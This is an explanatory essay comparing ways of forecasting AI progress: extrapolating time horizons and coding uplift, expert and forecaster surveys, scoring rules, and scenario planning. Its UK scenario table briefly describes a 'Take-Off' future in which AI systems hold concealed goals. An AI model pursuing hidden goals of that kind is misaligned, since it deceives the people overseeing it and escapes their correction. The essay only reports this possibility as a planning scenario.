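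The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked both the structure of the model and its fit to the data. One target was an accelerating version of the trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for an endless series of doublings, counting the first, is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

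If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this takes 100 months. The date therefore depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten, which nobody had measured, and only slightly on the starting horizon, which METR had measured. In the 10% case, starting from one minute instead of one hour would delay reaching 20,000 hours by about five months, compared with about thirty months if every doubling took five months.

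Eli Lifland, the model's main author, replied that the argument for acceleration is strongest at long horizons. Extending its horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier for an AI than extending it from one day to ten, since few thousand-year projects need a skill that hundred-year projects do not. He had also added a version in which the acceleration starts later, but was unsure this was the right way to model it. The authors had not looked closely at titotal's objections to the allowance for AI-assisted research, but said the allowance seemed intuitively reasonable. titotal acknowledged that a June 2025 update had improved some things, but maintained that most of the objections still stood.

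In December 2025 the authors replaced the model. The new one put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In their reply, they had defended their earlier estimate of this speedup only by intuition. They wrote that changes to the modelling had moved their views more than new evidence had. The original date had been only two or three years away, so the delay was at least as long as the original forecast period.

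### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, has three stages:

1. Coding. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizons to a level the authors judged sufficient for this, and worked out how much effective compute a developer would need to reach it.
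2. Research taste. The authors use this term for skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in learning from the results. The second milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher in this skill and makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. Takeoff. AI systems now improve their successors without human help. Progress speeds up if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is the same contest as between λ and β in Davidson's equation.

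The modelers assign a range to each uncertain input and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median date for a milestone is the date by which half of the runs reach it. In some runs, AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until companies build more compute.

The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder in December. He published a median of mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model leaves out. In August 2026, his colleague Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model. He lowered it to 60% because 70% felt overconfident.

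### A date from three numbers

By the summer of 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they explained that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, in a November METR report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

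Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. Uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one. The authors think the best simple model is one in which this gain doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for uplift today (U₀), 20x for uplift when the Automated Coder arrives (U₁) and 5 months for the doubling time (D). The gain, which is uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so the computed arrival date is May 2028.

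Other values the authors discuss give quite different dates. The last column assumes a start in mid-August 2026.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x (upper METR result) | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x (lower METR result) | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
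| 2x | 3.5 months (survey trend, adjusted) | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x (full model) | 25 | September 2028 |

Only two of these rows are based on a measurement. METR's study of developers found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The 4x is an average of the uplift Anthropic employees reported for themselves in April 2026. Kokotajlo chose 2x after considering both, along with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Today's uplift matters most among the values in the table, and the range of estimates for it produces dates that span two and a half years.

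The doubling time is also a judgement, though it started from data. In the Anthropic surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. If employees overstate the gain by the same factor in every survey, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is unaffected. If they overstate it more as enthusiasm for the tools grows, the true doubling time is longer.

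Nobody can measure the 20x figure, because no Automated Coder exists. But the forecast depends less on it than on the other two inputs. Raising it to 32x adds less than four months.

### How much the agreement between methods is worth

The full model can now use time horizons, uplift or revenue to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. For the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the leading AI company's annual revenue and guess how much it would earn once it had an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which they took as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust, though they remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because, he wrote, the methods had independently given basically the same answer.

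How much more confident he should be depends on whether the methods could have gone wrong separately. Suppose each method has a typical error of one year, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

√((1 + 2ρ) / 3) years

Averaging cuts the error from twelve months to about seven if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to about eleven if ρ is 0.8.

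The three dates are likely to be highly correlated, because each method sets only the amount of effective compute that the Automated Coder needs. The same model then calculates when companies will reach that amount, using the same assumptions about chips, algorithms and how much AI speeds up research. An error in any of those assumptions would shift all three dates in the same direction. The methods' data also overlap, since better coding tools raise time horizons, make engineers faster and bring in revenue. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026.

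The same person also chooses the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admitted that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for it. The choice of forecaster evidently mattered more than the choice of method, since the forecasters' own medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

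The agreement between the three methods is still some evidence against measurement errors. Test scores, opinion surveys and company accounts go wrong in different ways, so flawed test questions and employees' exaggerations would lead to the same date only by coincidence. The agreement is little evidence against errors in the parts of the model that all three methods share.

### How the forecasts moved

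The authors' targets have changed over the years, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The authors kept 2027 in the story because he still thought it the single most likely year. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. Since December 2025 they have published medians for the Automated Coder:

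| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2032, then early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around these medians are wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

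In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave four reasons for the change in April. Three were that METR had revised its test suite, newer models had kept up the fast trend, and both he and Lifland had shortened their estimates of how long a time horizon takes to double. The fourth was his impression of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder. He now thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his estimate of four months per doubling, so his impression of the model accounts for about a third of his eighteen-month revision.

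The largest change came in November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing employees. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports their finding that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR said the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, explains that an index combining many test scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. That is a 1.9-fold increase in the rate, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

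METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6. Outsiders can't check the 80% properly, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report.

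Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. All three anchoring methods shared the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so comparing them in August could not have revealed the problem.

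All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. They also went back to the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February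 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

Filtering the runs like this is a standard way to learn from new data, and it works well if the model is roughly right. But the filter kept only runs that the model had treated as very unlikely. When a model gives the actual result a 4% chance, the extreme inputs in those runs may be correct, or the model may have the wrong structure, in which case the surviving runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors published a list of possible reasons why the model had failed, but said they could not reach strong conclusions about which was right.

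Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying that their internal progress was fast.

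In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that progress is rapid. In OpenAI's data on its own research work, he finds that the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. It is also possible that progress is fast on tasks with clear goals and checkable results, which make up most of METR's index, and much slower on messier research work. The Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do the messy work too, so in that case February 2027 is probably too early.

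## The case for judged probabilities from experts and forecasters

Even people who build models use judgement, as Brendan Halstead did when he lowered his model's probability for the Automated Coder. Many forecasters use no model, or treat it as one piece of evidence among several, and state the probability they believe. They argue that people can weigh evidence that nobody knows how to put into an equation, and that being scored gives forecasters a reason to be accurate.

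Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* combines trends with judgments about what could speed up or slow down AI progress. He gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. METR's time horizons and similar trends point to the early end of this range. Alexander allows for earlier dates because AI may speed up AI research, and for later ones because AI may turn out to be bad at learning on the job, or a shortage of compute around 2028 may slow progress. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

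Nobody can calculate from a model how likely it is to be wrong in a way its builder never considered, so someone has to judge that probability. Alexander's allowance for such errors partly answers David Deutsch's complaint that forecasters leave out what nobody has thought of, although the size of the allowance is a guess.

### How scoring rewards an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its result into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

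Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Brier's rule is "proper", which means that a forecaster can expect her best score by reporting exactly what she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is q but reports p. The score she expects is

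q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Some rules that look sensible don't reward honesty in this way. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

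Readers can also use forecasters' scores to decide whom to trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used scores in a forecasting tournament on world politics in the early 2010s to identify the most accurate 2% or so of participants, whom he called superforecasters.

All of this works much less well for a question about 2060. At 5% interest, a prize of $1,000 payable in 2060 is worth about $190 today, and forecasters cannot learn from the result for 34 years. A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance of a milestone is 50%, someone who says 60% has a Brier score only 0.01 worse on average than someone who says 50%, but her score on that one question will be either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on luck.

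Organisers can score people on near-term questions instead, but people who predict the near term well may not predict the distant future well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about AI in 2025, so their scores give little reason to prefer either group's date.

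Organisers can also score each forecaster on how well she predicts other people's judgements, which takes months instead of decades. But this rewards her for predicting the consensus, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts relies on the knowledge of people who publish AI research and does not score their answers. Its surveys produced the dates of 2047 and 2042 for machines that beat people at every task. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she defends the method against what she considers widespread misunderstandings.

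The latest results from the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses two framings to find out when respondents expect a milestone. Some get the fixed-probabilities framing and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others get the fixed-years framing and estimate how likely the milestone is within set periods, such as 10 and 20 years. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

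A person with a settled view should give matching answers to both versions, but people tend to give later dates in the fixed-years version. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the dates by 10 to 15 years for the same definition of the target. AI researchers evidently work out a probability when asked rather than recalling a precise one, and the wording influences the result.

The change between rounds is more trustworthy than the date from any one round, because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the wording shifts every round's answers in the same direction by about the same amount, it cannot explain this drop.

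Who replies matters more. About 40% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted in a comment on AI Impacts' summary of that round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), that the true share would be only about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones. A similar bias could make the forecast dates too early, since researchers who expect dramatic progress may be keener to answer a survey about it. But Portfolio reports that the organisers think their sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers see the newest systems first and would probably have given earlier dates.

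Opinions within the sample also differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 extinction question ran from 0% to 70%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critic objected that framing a question around extinction encourages the worry the organisers want to measure. That may have raised the average, but it hardly explains why people who read the same question gave such different answers.

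A narrow spread would not have been much better evidence by itself. Kauk asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data. People can similarly agree because they read the same blogs and talk to the same colleagues.

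### A tournament and a standing panel

In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to find out whether argument would bring their forecasts closer together. Over about four months, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then argued in mixed teams. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. For long-range questions, they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

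One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The experts then heard from people with excellent forecasting records, and the superforecasters heard from people who knew far more about AI. After months of argument, few on either side had changed their minds, and the gap had barely narrowed.

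This result is a problem for anyone who relies on judgement. If the groups had disagreed because each lacked facts that the other had, sharing those facts should have reduced the disagreement. They seem to have started from different views of how readily the world changes, and none of the questions that would be settled within a few years tested those views directly. Readers have to decide whether to trust subject knowledge or a record of accuracy on other subjects.

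Wording also distorts very small probabilities the most. In a survey of the public that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Forecasts of a median date for AGI are less exposed to this problem because forecasters don't have to choose between tiny numbers.

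In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track what people believe about AI and why. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had mapped the full range of views in this way. The panel began with 339 experts and answers new questions roughly every month. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts replied: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

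Experts and superforecasters differ little on this panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also reports, in its headings, no systematic differences between the four professions. Leaders of the top AI companies expect much faster progress than the median expert, and the public expects much slower progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

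The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with wording. It asked its panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", which rules out a majority, or because they see a 23% chance that every panelist will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. After criticism from titotal and others, the institute corrected its report to give the figure as an expected share of the panel.

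### What the panel's date of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers to two questions about AGI, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, as did superforecasters. The second was when this will happen if it does. The median expert said 2050, and superforecasters said 2047. People often quote the panel as expecting AGI by 2050, which leaves out the condition.

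The institute's target requires a commercially available system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The date changes if the condition is removed. Experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, all on the assumption that agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast:

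| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Based on these figures, the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, not 2050. This is an approximation, because the product of the two medians may differ from the median of the experts' individual products.

On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's, and a 70% chance that it would be at least comparable to electricity's. Even the lower figure is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may expect AI to transform society without meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI, or their answers to the two questions may be inconsistent.

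### Metaculus, and the conditions on other dates

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Users earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their forecasts into a community prediction that gives more weight to recent ones. The site has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test, school mathematics and an old video game. The harder one requires the system to pass a longer, tougher Turing test and to assemble a model car.

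In Metaculus's list of AGI questions for July 2026, the median forecast is August 2028 for the easier target, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts once put these targets about 50 years away, but only about five by 2025, even when the target included robotics. Forecasters choose whether to take part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. But they can update their forecasts at any time, whereas AI Impacts' newest answers were already more than 18 months old when it published them.

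The 18-year gap between Metaculus's 2032 and the panel's 2050 is not a simple disagreement. A system could pass a fixed set of tests long before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants at an affordable price. Each date also has its own condition or limit, which people usually drop when they quote it:

| Forecast | Even odds by | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2042 | Human science continues without major disruption |
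| LEAP, experts | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2032 | The developer announces the system publicly |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2034 | AI is able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone uses it for them |

The limit makes a large difference in Alexander's case, because he sees only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

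A loose definition of AGI can move its forecast date to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Popper's argument about undiscovered ideas applies most to this second group. The sample is small, and the report does not show how Cybernews chose it.

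### Deciding without a stated probability

People have to make decisions that depend on how likely transformative AI is. Forecasters can give this reply to critics who say that a number without a derivation has no foundation. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrived by 2040 and nothing otherwise. On these figures alone, the programme is worth its cost if the chance is above 5%. Ministers who reject it because nobody can know the future are acting as though the chance were below 5%, but because they don't state that estimate, nobody can question their reasons for it.

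Karnofsky makes a similar point about people who find transformative AI this century "too wild" to take seriously. He thinks this reaction usually reflects an implicit probability, based on some simple way of looking at the past, and that writing the probability down helps. For example, someone might reason that researchers have tried and failed for decades, so they will probably keep failing.

Laplace's rule is the simplest way to estimate the chance that an unbroken run will end. If all we know is that the sun has risen on each of the last n days, the chance that it will fail to rise at least once in the next m days is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, AI researchers had failed for about 65 years by 2021, so by this rule the chance of success in the 15 years to 2036 would be 15/81, or about 19%.

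The rule gives probabilities that are too high, because it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. The report that Karnofsky cites for the 20% chance by 2100 extends the method and estimates an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Someone who acts as though the chance were close to zero therefore needs a reason beyond the long record of failure.

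This argument shows that people who must act cannot avoid probabilities, but it does not show that any particular probability is accurate. Often they only need to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. The 8% by 2036 and the LEAP experts' rough 20% by 2039 are both above the 5% that would justify the government's programme, so ministers would not have to choose between them. For extinction from AI, the tournament's experts said 3% and its superforecasters 0.38%. If a programme against it were worth its cost only above 1%, ministers would have to decide which group to believe, but they would at least know what the groups disagreed about.

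## The case for conditional scenarios in place of dates

Popper thought that social scientists should still make predictions. He wanted them to work out what people's actions would bring about, including effects nobody intended, and to tell governments what cannot be done. He thought the laws of nature already ruled things out in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. He offered similar claims about society in *The Poverty of Historicism*, for instance that a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm goods and lower the cost of living at the same time. A minister can act on that claim without knowing what food will cost in any particular year.

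Some people who advise governments on AI want forecasters to describe what would follow from a choice or a set of conditions, without predicting whether or when those conditions will hold.

### What a bare probability leaves out

Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether any course of action would change that chance. Suppose an AI accident would cost $100 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, and that a safety law would cost $3 billion. The law would be worth passing if it cut the chance to 15%, because that would reduce the expected cost of accidents by $5 billion, but the $3 billion would be wasted if the chance stayed at 20%. The 20% forecast is compatible with either outcome, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how their dates and probabilities would change under different investment, strategic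 or diplomatic choices.

This criticism applies mainly to decisions meant to change the event. A town considering sandbags cannot affect the rain, so it needs to know the chance of a flood and how well sandbags work. Ministers deciding on the government programme that would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrived by 2040 were in a similar position. But they could weigh its cost against a probability only because they already had the $20 billion figure, which is a conditional prediction.

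Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and under-prepared for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. If AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or did more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise any plan that assumed slow progress.

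A government with such triggers can wait for evidence instead of relying on a date, provided the evidence leaves enough time to act. If AI went from doing half of AI research to far surpassing humans within six months, a plan that took two years to carry out would finish too late. The government still needs to forecast how long that transition would take, and nobody has observed one.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against probabilities in policy

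Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Sarma and colleagues. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI:

- A forecaster can count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases that resemble the extinction of humanity by AI.
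- She can calculate the probability from a tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists.
- She can use her own judgement, but then the number only expresses how she feels, and the precision is false.

They also think a track record is little help, because scores on ordinary questions don't measure how well someone estimates very small chances. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the 3% forecast by experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will receive a Brier score penalty of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% a penalty of about 0.00001. The experts' estimate was about eight times as high, but their scores would differ by less than a thousandth of a point.

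Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on private judgement is not such a reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm, whichever view of AI's future is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for extinction, where there are no past cases to count. It is weaker for a question such as whether AI will complete week-long programming tasks by 2028, because forecasters have years of measurements to start from and will soon see the result. The argument also doesn't answer the objection that ministers who decline to act are relying on a probability too. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, which is surely sensible, but only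 because an invasion seems so unlikely.

### Scenario sets

The simplest alternative to a probability is a small set of contrasting futures. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that government departments could test their policies against each one. The office gives no likelihoods, and it leaves out any response by the UK government so that a department can add its own policy and work out what would change.

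Its method dates from an earlier set of scenarios, made in 2023. With the help of more than 70 experts, officials picked five important and highly uncertain factors, such as AI capability and international cooperation. They defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes in pairs and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, the office split labour displacement from adoption to make six factors, and scored each from 1 to 5.

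| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth, limited job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Modest growth, considerable job losses, widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
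| Transformation Economy | The same | Many cognitive workers lose their jobs, and profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, AI systems with concealed goals |

AI has about the same abilities in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but a British employment minister would face quite different problems in each. Even if she knew exactly when AI would reach that level, she would not know which problems to expect.

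In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ only in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and create variants of the scenarios by changing some of the ratings. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of continued progress, systems remain poor at learning and remembering. Planners can use the variants to test whether a policy depends on one ability.

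In both sets, experts wrote the effects that would follow from the assumptions, without a tested rule for deriving them. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, but acknowledges that laws, habits or a shortage of computing power could prevent this. So these scenarios have the form that Popper recommended, but lack the testing he expected of a scientific claim.

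### Climate projections

Climate scientists have a better-tested way to get from assumptions to effects. For its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used five main paths for future emissions, each based on a different story about population, technology and policy. Research groups fed these paths into models of the atmosphere and oceans. The panel's best estimates of warming by the end of this century ranged from 1.4°C above late-nineteenth-century levels on the lowest path to 4.4°C on the highest.

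On the middle path, the best estimate was 2.7°C, with a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C. That range reflects uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given quantity of emissions. The much larger difference between the lowest and highest paths reflects what people might do. A government can therefore see how much of the uncertainty depends on human choices without anyone forecasting those choices.

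AI researchers cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty as cleanly. Their closest equivalent to climate models is scaling laws, which predict a model's error, but a minister wants to know about unemployment or cyberattacks.

### Planning for several futures at once

Once planners have a set of futures, they can look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington for 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations. They mapped two very different futures and worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a computerised version of this approach, robust decision making, in the early 2000s. They run a policy through thousands of simulated futures, find the ones in which it fails and use those failures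 to improve the policy.

A common way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's cost in a given future and the cost of the best available policy in that future. Suppose a government is considering a retraining programme. The costs below include the programme and the harm from unemployment.

| Policy | Cost if AI progress is slow | Cost if it is rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
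| No programme | $0 | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| Large programme now | $12 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Small programme that can expand | $3 billion | $16 billion | $6 billion |

The small programme is not the cheapest choice in either future, but it has the lowest maximum regret, meaning the most it could cost beyond the cheapest choice for the future that occurs. The government can therefore choose it without estimating the probability of rapid progress.

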